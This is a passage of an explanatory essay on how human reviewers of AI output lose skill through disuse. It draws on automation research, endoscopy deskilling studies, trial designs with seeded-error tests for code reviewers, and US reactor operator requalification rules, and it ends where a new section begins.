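# Keeping human overseers competent when AI handles nearly all cases

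## Why people who rarely have to step in get worse at it

Human oversight of AI means that people, called overseers, monitor or review what an AI system does and stop or correct it when it is wrong. Lawmakers rely heavily on it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and requires the organisations that use those systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

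When a machine handles nearly every case, the person overseeing it gets little practice at the cases it gets wrong. Engineers saw this problem in chemical plants and cockpits long before people oversaw AI. When people have to take over from automation they have been watching, they are slower and perform worse than people who have been doing the task all along. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this the out-of-the-loop problem. One cause is skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of use. Nuclear regulators cannot wait for a real emergency to find out whether skills have lapsed, so they require reactor operators to practise and sit examinations for as long as they hold a licence.

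### What a company claims when it counts on its reviewers

At a hypothetical software company, coding agents (AI systems that write and alter software over many steps with little human direction) produce the software changes, and a team of human reviewers reads 2,000 of them a month. About 2 of those are harmful. One might delete the check that stops a customer from opening another customer's invoices.

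The company has to show that this is safe enough, so it writes a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In it the company claims that the reviewers catch 90 percent of harmful changes, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning that they wrongly flag one harmless change in twenty. The risk reduction that a safety case may claim from a human action is the credit for that action. Here the sum takes two lines, each multiplying errors per month by the share missed:

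- Without reviewers: 2 harmful changes × 100 percent missed = 2 a month reach customers.
- With reviewers: 2 harmful changes × 10 percent missed = 0.2 a month, or one every five months.

The company credits its human reviewers with stopping 1.8 of the 2 harmful changes that reach them each month, which assumes they catch 90 percent. If their true catch rate has slipped to 50 percent, one harmful change gets through each month, five times the 0.2 the company claims, while the safety case still gives the old figure.

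Each month, reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of the 1,998 harmless changes, or about 100, and correctly flag fewer than 2 harmful ones, so about one flag in 57 is right. If ten people share the work evenly, each sees a harmful change about once every five months.

Hazardous industries have already counted on people as a safeguard without properly testing them. *Competence Assessment and Major Accident Prevention* (Wright, Berman and Turner, 2003), a study for Britain's safety regulator, found that many companies running hazardous sites based their safety cases on an assumption that their staff were experienced and competent. Under British rules on major accident hazards that took effect in April 1999, companies can no longer rely on that assumption without testing it. The study's most telling case is the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, where a heat exchanger that had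 become brittle with cold ruptured on restart. The plant's operators had taken training on this danger. When asked what a certain valve was for, they said it prevented "thermal damage", which was the manual's wording, but they did not know what thermal damage was. When an operator got an answer wrong, a trainer explained again, asked whether the operator now understood, and ticked the box if the operator said yes.

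The invented company is simpler than real ones, but its reviewers' position is common. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe agents that carry out multi-step tasks on a large scale, while users must approve actions and check outputs that arrive faster than they can meaningfully review them.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people who rarely have to step in get worse at it. It is mainly about process plants, where an operator watches automatic controls and takes over when something abnormal happens. Bainbridge first argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate everything possible, leaving the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate.

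When automation takes over the easier tasks, the operator loses the practice they supplied. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. The finer parts of that skill fade first without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore be a beginner again, and will also struggle to tell whether an odd response from the plant comes from a fault or from their own clumsy handling. Knowledge fades in much the same way, because how easily people retrieve it depends on how often they use it. It develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, so people retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

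Operators take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they face work that requires more skill than average with less skill than average.

Bainbridge's still-quoted conclusion from this is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Frequent alarms give a plant's operators plenty of experience in the ordinary course of work. When alarms are rare, operators have to get that experience elsewhere, and someone has to pay for it.

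Bainbridge's argument about knowledge applies to people who read code, though her argument about the delicate handling of valves does not. She holds that people retain knowledge by using it and getting feedback. The reviewers read 2,000 changes a month but get very little feedback, because nearly every change is correct and a reviewer who approves a harmful one may not hear about it for months, if ever. Reading correct code probably preserves some knowledge, but only measurement can show how much.

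Bainbridge raised two further worries that also apply to AI. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from manual work, and that the next generation would never gain those skills. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about people who use AI agents for work they never learned to do themselves. Her second worry was that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She thought a person could judge only at a higher level whether a decision was acceptable, and that the task was impossible where human judgement was inadequate to begin with. More practice would not solve that problem. A code reviewer is in a better position as long as they can still tell a dangerous change from a safe one.

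She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Because simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has anticipated, she also recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosing problems, and she cautioned against expecting written procedures to cover everything. She advised against deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

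*Ironies of Automation* contains almost no numbers and nothing on how quickly skills fade, but later work supports its argument. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three fields, concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Researchers have since measured weaker unaided performance in doctors and airline pilots who work with automation. Skill-retention research that Gan and Gan cite also finds that unused skills fade faster in cognitive tasks, and in tasks that demand accuracy, than in physical ones, which is a concern for anyone whose job is to read code closely.

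Bainbridge did not explain why organisations would fail to make the investment. Gan and Gan offer an explanation in which managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it. In their model, an organisation has an automated checker and human experts, and it decides how much practice to pay for. The better the checker, the fewer additional errors extra human skill removes while the checker is working, so the less that skill is worth paying for.

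In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker finds 99.3 percent of errors while its checker is running, and the one with the worst finds 86.8 percent. But the organisation with the best checker pays for no routine practice. When its checker first fails, it detects 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for the organisation with the worst checker. These figures come from a model, so they show the direction of the incentive but not its size in any real company. The gap also narrows to 6 points within ten periods, because retraining in the model starts at once. Still, the incentive directly opposes Bainbridge's advice to train people most where automation fails least, because a cost-minimising manager will want to buy the least training there.

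### Slow takeovers by people who have forgotten nothing

A takeover can go badly because the overseer's skills have decayed or because the overseer isn't aware of the immediate situation. Laboratory work on the out-of-the-loop problem mostly concerns awareness. Gan and Gan trace the distinction between skill and awareness to a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris. A 1997 experiment shows how researchers study awareness.

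In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had thirty university students eliminate coloured boxes of various sizes as they moved towards a deadline at the centre of a display. Students were rewarded for each box they eliminated and penalised for each one that got through. There were always too many boxes to clear, so the students needed a strategy. The study compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, which divided four functions between person and computer: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out.

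Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation cut out three times at random moments, and the student had to run everything by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the display three times and asked the student what was there, what it meant, and what would happen next.

While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes when they did the thinking and the computer helped carry out their choices or carried them out entirely. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate the strategy. However, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2000, Endsley reported that, across the same ten levels, people were slowest to recover from failures when the system let them queue up tasks in advance, the arrangement that left them furthest out of the loop. An organisation that judges a way of working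 by its results on ordinary days can therefore choose one that goes badly when the automation fails.

The participants were students shooting at coloured boxes, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to professional reviewers. But the trials were too short for anyone to forget the task. Lost skill can hardly explain a slow recovery within ten minutes, but losing track of the situation can.

### Three failures that look the same from outside

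In the earlier example, a reviewer approves the change that deletes the invoice check, and the log records an approval. That could have happened in at least three ways, and each needs a different fix.

The reviewer may have lost the skill. Five years ago, when they wrote such code every week, they would have noticed the missing check immediately. Now they miss it, even with the whole file open and an hour to spare. The remedy is practice at finding such errors, with feedback, and a periodic test of whether the practice is working.

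Reviewers can also fail with their skills intact, because they have not followed the situation. For example, after AI agents have spent a week reorganising invoice pages, a reviewer may approve a deletion that looks like the removal of a duplicate, not knowing that the other copy was removed on Tuesday. More practice will not help this reviewer, who needs information and time to absorb it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The modern counterpart is a display that shows what the AI is doing as it does it. According to the National Academies (2022), the American scientific advisory body, this kind of real-time transparency makes up for a significant part of the out-of-the-loop deficit. Kaber and Endsley would go further and redesign the work so that the person keeps an active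 share of it.

Finally, a reviewer may have both the skill and the facts but still defer to an automated analysis that has passed the change. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output or to miss problems it fails to flag. The 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet on take-off from Detroit, which killed all but one of those aboard, fits this pattern. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly, the automatic warning they relied on failed to sound, and they did not check for themselves.

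Training is a poor remedy for deference. Research that Gan and Gan summarise finds that experts fall into automation bias as well, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it. Changing the order of work looks more promising. Mitchell and colleagues report that people agree with an AI's decision more readily when they see it before they have formed their own, which suggests making reviewers record a verdict before the software displays one. (Plain inattention can produce the same approval, since even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.)

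A company can tell these failures apart by giving the same reviewer a comparable harmful change, with a proper briefing, ample time and no AI verdict on the screen. If the reviewer still misses it, the skill is probably gone. If the reviewer catches it, the company can then remove the briefing in one test and restore the AI verdict in another to see which change brings the misses back. The comparison needs many trials, because a single one proves little.

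Writing on AI oversight often treats these three problems as one. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, describe under the heading of diminishing oversight ability experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Those are bad habits, but a reviewer can have both and still be able to find the error when made to look. A manager who mistook them for lost skill would buy training and see no improvement. Mistaking lost skill for one of the other problems does more harm, because a company can change a screen or add a briefing as soon as it notices the need, but lost skill takes time to rebuild. Gan and Gan observe that training that begins after the trouble starts cannot protect the decisions people make before it takes effect.

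## Finding out whether skill is being lost, and how fast

Before the software company pays for practice, it needs to know whether its reviewers are losing the ability to catch harmful changes, and whether that takes weeks or years. Asking the reviewers won't settle this. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that professionals may not realise how far their skills have slipped, and often play the loss down. The company's ordinary results can also hide the loss, because a good AI checker can keep the combined catch rate high while the reviewers get worse. The company needs to test how well experienced people do without the AI after working with it for a long time, and compare that with how well they would have done had they never had it. Researchers have rarely measured this, and the best-known attempt comes from medicine.

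### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

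Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy between 25 November and 14 December 2021, as part of a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

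Before the AI tool was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4 percent. The drop is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

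These doctors still did nearly half of their examinations unaided after the tool arrived, and they averaged only about 39 AI-assisted examinations each in the period the researchers analysed. That is very little disuse for people with decades of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who lean on the AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A habit like that could plausibly form within three months, but it is harder to believe that doctors would forget how to recognise an adenoma in that time.

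### How well the finding stands up to its critics

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made the same point about timing in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He also noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He added that new technology often brings other changes in how a department works, which the study did not measure.

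The workload objection is weaker than it looks, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown far less than the study's figures suggest. But the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find, which is a separate problem.

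Differences between the patients are harder to dismiss. Those examined after the tool arrived had a median age of 59, compared with 62 before, and age was the strongest predictor of finding an adenoma. More of them were men, which should have raised detection. The researchers adjusted for both, but they only divided age into under 60 and 60 or over, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined. They also lacked withdrawal times (how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out), which might have shown whether the doctors had just sped up.

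*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another published objection: neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if skill had really been lost. The data support this objection only weakly. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is almost exactly as large a proportional fall as in the headline rate, but this measure is noisier, so the decline was not statistically significant. The rate for advanced adenomas did stay flat, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but they are so rare that the data cannot exclude a fall of nearly half.

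A bigger worry is that much of the result may come from a few people. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 percent to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2 percent to 22.4 percent, a change that could easily be chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest drops, as one would expect if high rates were partly luck, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. This effect does not explain why rates at the two low-scoring centres also fell, by about 1 point and 4 points, but drops that small are only weak evidence on their own.

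Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the result more favorably in a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggested that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden stretches of bowel. They think this becomes dangerous only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work hypothesis-generating. Sánchez (2026) likewise treats the work as a signal from a single study open to confounding in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

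The Polish data are decent evidence that unaided detection fell after AI arrived, and poor evidence that anyone forgot anything.

### Two studies that found no decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. (Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.) Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

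The six experienced doctors scored 28.3 percent before they had the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final unaided rate differed significantly from its first.

For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, so the study is evidence against a drop as large as the Polish estimate but not against a smaller one. The AI also gave these doctors no measurable benefit while it was on, so they may have relied on it too little for their skills to decline. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning during their roughly two years in the study could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in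 the final phase.

Timing may reconcile the two results. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Unaided performance could drop while people use the tool and recover once they go back to working without it. An average over 100 or more examinations would then hide the drop, because the later examinations would offset the poor early ones. This matters for the software company because its reviewers will be in the Polish doctors' position on the day its AI checker fails, and will be in the Norwegians' position only after weeks of unaided work.

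The other reassuring study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), ran for longer. It tracked a Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, matched so that the patients in each half were similar. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors took part. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

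Three years is long enough for forgetting to show, but because only half the rooms had AI, unaided work remained a routine part of the centre's practice. The result therefore says more about a mixed way of working than about people who always have the AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the study, also cautions that it covers a single centre and that developers of the AI system were among its authors. (The same editorial describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, since all 19 were veterans.)

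The choice of what to count also matters. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter on the Japanese data, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. This concerns performance with the tool rather than lost skill, but it is relevant to any company that measures its reviewers, because the total number of errors caught can hold steady while reviewers miss more of the serious ones.

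None of these studies covers people who have handed a task over completely for many years, but older research does. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes research published in 2018 by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, on accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This loss of skill followed a far longer and more complete break from the work than any of the endoscopists had.

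### What pilots and older retention research add

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades but must still be able to fly by hand. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in simulators and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) examined 126 randomly selected airline pilots flying a precision approach by hand. Gan and Gan summarise the result as showing that recent practice predicted performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school.

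The finding should concern any organisation that assumes its most senior people are safe from skill loss. But while the researchers chose the pilots at random, they did not randomly assign how much each pilot practised. Pilots who fly by hand more often may do so because they are good at it and enjoy it, or because their routes and aircraft differ. The study shows that a lack of recent practice is a useful warning sign, but not how much an extra hour of practice would help.

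In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found in simulators that pilots who relied on automation kept their hand control better than the thinking that manual flight requires. If code review is similar, a reviewer might still move fluently through a file but no longer work out how a deletion would affect the rest of the system. A test that only checks whether someone can operate the review software would not detect this loss.

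General research on skill retention is consistent with this. In a quantitative review, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) found that, as mentioned earlier, unused skills fade faster in cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than in physical ones. Vlasblom, Pennings and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of safety-critical professions and found that retention depends on the initial training, on practice or refreshers, and on how complex the task is. Overlearning, which means continuing to practice a skill after first mastering it, also helps.

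This work suggests that code reviewers are among those at risk of losing skill, but it doesn't establish how fast they will decline. Much of it concerns skills that people have stopped using, whereas the company's reviewers read code every day but lack the experience of finding something badly wrong in it. A safety case for code review should therefore not use a decay rate measured in pilots or endoscopists.

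### Designs that can isolate the loss

The studies so far compare different things, and a decline in each could have a different innocent explanation.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work before and after the AI arrives (Budzyń and colleagues) | Whether unaided performance changed | Whether the cases, the workload, people's effort or their skill changed |
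| Before, during and after use (Pedersen and colleagues) | Whether a loss persists once people work unaided again | A short dip that renewed practice repairs; ordinary learning over the same months |
| AI in half the rooms for years (Okumura and colleagues) | The long-run trend in unaided work | What happens to people who never work unaided |
| Test scores set against recent practice (Haslbeck and Hoermann) | Whether people with more recent practice perform better | Whether the practice made them better |
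| AI introduced to teams in random order (Gan and Gan) | Whether the AI caused a change | Whether people forgot or stopped trying, unless the tests separate the two |

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the missing comparison an exact definition. Their "skilling effect" at a given moment is:

skilling effect = average result of people who had the AI on every case until now and have just lost it − average result of the same people if they had never had it

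A negative value means that people who have used the AI now perform worse without it than they would have if they had never used it. The last term can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from a randomly chosen group that never received the AI.

Most trials of AI assistance can't supply this number. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use of a tool. Many trials give the same person some cases with the AI and some without, then treat the latter as a fair measure of unaided work. The Polish figures show how this can mislead. After the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with it and 22.4 percent without it, an apparent benefit of 2.9 points. But before the AI arrived, they had found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations. If the patients were comparable, the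 AI had not improved detection and only looked helpful because the unaided rate had dropped.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to four schedules: always using the AI, never using it, starting at different times, and stopping at different times. The unaided performance of people who stopped can then be compared with that of people who never used the AI. A company that has already given the AI to everyone can't form a group that never used it, but it can still have people stop at different times and measure how their performance changes over the first days and weeks without it.

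Gan and Gan propose a version for an organisation about to adopt an AI checker: a stepped-wedge trial, in which every team eventually gets the tool, in random order. For example, a larger software company with ten review teams might give the checker to two more teams each quarter. The researchers measure every team's unaided skill before the rollout, then test all ten at intervals with the checker switched off. In the third quarter, six teams have had the checker for different lengths of time and four have never used it. If skill fades with use, the teams that started earliest should do worst. A drop in all ten would point to another cause, such as harder code.

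To avoid biasing the comparison, the tasks and test cases have to stay similar in kind and difficulty throughout. Teams that work closely together should start using the checker at the same time, so that habits don't spread from teams that have it to teams that don't. The analysis has to account for other changes over time, since by design more teams have the checker later on. The researchers also record how much people rely on the checker and how much practice and training they get.

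Random order controls for case mix and general trends, but it doesn't by itself show why a team got worse, because reviewers who have stopped looking hard would also score lower. Gan and Gan suggest also assigning extra training at random, to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline. The earlier test with ample time and no AI verdict would help too, and telling reviewers that errors are present makes lack of effort a less likely explanation for a miss.

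Waiting for real outages is a poor substitute for such a study. Gan and Gan note that a difficult change to the system can disable the checker and make the reviewers' work harder at the same time, so bad results during an outage don't prove that skills had faded.

### What the company should record and test

A company with ten reviewers is too small for a convincing trial of this kind, but it can avoid the gaps that weakened the Polish study. For each reviewer, it should log how many changes they read with and without the AI checker, how long they took, what kind of code it was, and how busy the team was. It should also log the practice each reviewer did, rather than rely on job titles or attendance sheets. In 2016, government auditors found that the American aviation regulator, which had encouraged pilots to fly by hand more often, was poorly placed to determine how often they did. Van de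 Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI as separate indicators, which the company can do from the same log.

The most valuable measurement is a test of unaided skill before the AI arrives, which most organisations will have missed. After that, the evidence supports testing both early and late. A test at about three months could reveal a change as quick as the one in Poland, and yearly tests could detect slower forgetting like the accountants'. At each test, the company should score the first unaided cases separately from later ones. Reviewers who start badly but recover within a few dozen changes have probably become used to relying on the checker, while those who don't recover need retraining.

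Ordinary work can't supply enough errors for any of this. With 2 harmful changes a month, the team would need more than four years to see 100, and a single reviewer would need about forty years. The company therefore has to plant known errors, called seeded errors, among changes it has already verified. These should be new to the reviewers and of the kind the safety case says reviewers catch. Some should come from unfamiliar parts of the code, because an AI checker may fail when the work moves into areas it wasn't built for.

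The more seeded errors a test contains, the smaller the decline the company can detect. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, about 20 harmful changes in each test are usually enough to detect a fall in a team's catch rate from 90 to 50 percent. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent takes about 200. These figures assume that every reading is independent, so a team whose reviewers share the same blind spots would need more. A small test that finds no significant decline therefore rules out little more than a collapse in the catch rate.

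The test also has to score false alarms. Suppose reviewers still catch 90 percent of harmful changes, but now wrongly flag 20 percent of harmless ones, up from 5 percent. They have lost some of their ability to tell the two apart and are compensating by flagging more changes. Gan and Gan use the sensitivity index, or d′, which combines both rates in one number by converting each to a position on the normal curve and taking the difference. In this example d′ falls from 2.93 to 2.12, although the catch rate is unchanged. Gan and Gan estimate that for a team that catches half of errors with 5 percent false alarms, a test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 clean cases, which are easy to obtain, reduces the standard error to 0.16.

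Repeated tests also measure how fast skill is lost. The simplest way is to retest people after a period with little practice or training and calculate the retention rate, the share of their measured ability that remains. Where people have practised, Gan and Gan would estimate the effects of practice and time together by relating each score to the previous one and to the practice logged in between. Luck makes the loss look faster than it is, because a reviewer who did well partly by chance will tend to score lower next time even if no skill has faded. Gan and Gan would correct for this by splitting each test into two independent halves and using one to adjust for the chance error in the other. They also warn that, in their illustration, a single test of 100 errors and 100 clean cases is too imprecise to detect the loss over one period, so a small company should pool its reviewers' results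 or wait longer between tests.

Testing may show that reviewers are not losing skill. Gan and Gan allow that the loss may be weak for a task if unaided ability stays stable while practice falls. If the test was large enough to detect a decline that matters, the company could reasonably postpone a costly practice programme and keep testing. Finding no decline among ten reviewers with a handful of seeded errors would not justify the delay.

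## How reactor operators are kept qualified

The software company could need years to measure how fast its reviewers lose skill, but reactor operators already follow a fixed schedule of minimum hours in the control room, practice in handling faults, and repeated examinations.

### Two years as a licensed operator

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor operator individually, and the licence covers one named plant. An operator works the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators. The conditions of the licence appear in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* (eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). At a power reactor, the main ones are:

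| What the operator must do | How often |
|---|---|
| Work seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts | Every calendar quarter |
| Pass an operating test | Every year |
| Carry out 12 listed manoeuvres and faults | Every year |
| Carry out 15 further listed faults | Every two years |
| Complete a training programme and pass a comprehensive written examination | At most every 24 months |
| Have a medical examination | Every two years |
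| Renew the licence | Every six years |

The shift minimum is a recency requirement, meaning that a person must have a minimum amount of recent practice to perform the role. It comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about an eighth of a full-time job. Under the definitions in eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, a shift counts only if the operator holds a post on the crew that requires a licence, carries out its duties and is responsible for them, so watching a colleague do the work does not count.

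Operators who miss the minimum keep their licences but may not work the controls. To return, they must work at least 40 hours of shifts under a licensed colleague, in the post they are going back to. Those hours must include a complete plant tour and all required shift handovers. The employer must also certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

A tour and a set of handovers mostly restore an operator's knowledge of the plant's current condition, such as which pump is out for repair, and only partly restore lost skill. A normal shift at a well-run reactor has no emergency, so by Bainbridge's argument, working the required hours will not by itself preserve the ability to handle one. The software company should consider this before copying the rule, because its reviewers would easily meet any minimum number of hours and still rarely see a harmful change.

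### Rehearsing faults that may never happen

The rest of the timetable covers emergencies that don't come up on ordinary shifts. The yearly items include starting up and shutting down the reactor, making large power changes by hand, and coping with a loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater (the water turned into steam). The items repeated every two years include a control rod in the wrong position, a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. The last item is the closest on the list to an AI overseer's job, because the operator has to notice that the automation has gone wrong and deal with it.

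Operators can do some of this on the real plant and the rest on a simulator. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise as well as for working the controls. The training programme must also include lectures on subjects where examination results or plant experience show weaknesses, regular review of every abnormal and emergency procedure, and updates on changes to the plant's design.

The NRC may, however, let a plant replace the listed exercises, the lectures and the prescribed evaluations with a programme that the plant has derived from an analysis of its operators' jobs. The plant must still give the written examination and the yearly operating test.

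Operators at most American plants practise on a simulator known in the rules as "plant-referenced". It models one particular plant's systems and control-room consoles, and operators use that plant's own procedures in it. It must respond as the real plant should to operators' actions and to normal running, upsets and accidents. If applicants for a first licence use it to gain the required experience at the controls, its physics must also match the reactor's most recent fuel load.

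A simulator can stop matching the plant as the plant changes, and operators could then spend years practicing a response that would not work in the real control room. The owner therefore has to test the simulator throughout its life, keep each set of results for four years and correct any discrepancies. Before an examination or inspection, the owner must also make any uncorrected test failures available to the NRC.

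### How examiners mark a crew and its members

The employer writes and marks these examinations, and NRC inspectors check that it does so properly. The inspectors follow the NRC procedure *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), which took effect in January 2025.

The written exam should have at least 30 questions, sampling topics from reactor physics to emergency procedures. Inspectors count a question as flawed if an operator could answer it just by looking it up in a manual. This guards against the kind of testing that failed at Longford, where operators could repeat the manual's wording without understanding it. If more than 20 percent of the questions are flawed, the inspectors review a second version of the exam.

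In one part of the operating test, each operator performs at least five short tasks. Two are in the control room or simulator, two are out in the plant, and the fifth can be of any kind. In at least 40 percent of the tasks, the usual method does not work and the operator must use another. Inspectors consider a task too easy if it tests only memory, and too hard if it has more than 30 steps or takes over 45 minutes.

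In the other part, a whole crew deals with simulated emergencies, and every operator takes part in at least two. Each scenario contains at least five malfunctions. One must come after the crew has started using its emergency procedures, so the crew has to stay alert after diagnosing the first problem.

Each scenario also includes at least two critical tasks, which the crew must get right. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* explains how to write one. "If pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump" is not precise enough, because it has no lower limit. An operator could let the pressure fall to zero, start the pump and still meet the standard. Examiners need to agree beforehand on the point at which the operator has failed.

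Examiners give the crew a single result, but they can also fail an individual for their own part in the scenario. When the NRC piloted this kind of examination, it put the simulator first, so examiners who saw an operator struggle there could then choose individual tasks that tested the same weakness. This makes it harder for a weak operator to pass because the rest of the crew is strong.

The procedure also covers cheating and leaks. Different crews sit their tests in different weeks, so fewer than half of the items may repeat from one week to the next. Examiners keep operators who have finished a task away from those who have not, and an operator who helped to write questions may not be tested on them. Under the federal rules, an activity compromises an examination, regardless of intent, if it affected fair and consistent testing or would have done so had nobody detected it.

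### What happens after a failure

An operator who fails an examination goes through remedial training and takes a new one. The federal rule lets the NRC demand evidence of that training before the operator returns to work, and inspectors check whether the employer took the operator off shift. The retest has to be as demanding as the part the operator failed, so an operator who failed the written paper takes another of at least 30 questions. None of the original items may reappear unchanged. A simulator scenario must be altered enough that the correct response to each event is different, so that an operator can't pass by memorising the earlier responses.

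Failures also count against the plant. After each round of examinations, inspectors calculate the share of operators who failed any part and the share of crews that failed. If either exceeds 20 percent, the NRC records a deficiency in the plant's performance. At a plant with six crews, two failed crews are enough. If half or more fail, the agency considers a full inspection of the plant's training. It can also run the examination itself if it loses confidence in the plant's ability to examine its own people. For rule violations, the penalties listed in the NRC's *Oversight Program* include fines and the suspension or loss of a licence.

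This second layer is useful because one operator may fail because of a bad week, but when a quarter of the operators fail together, the more likely cause is their training.

### From Three Mile Island to examinations run by employers

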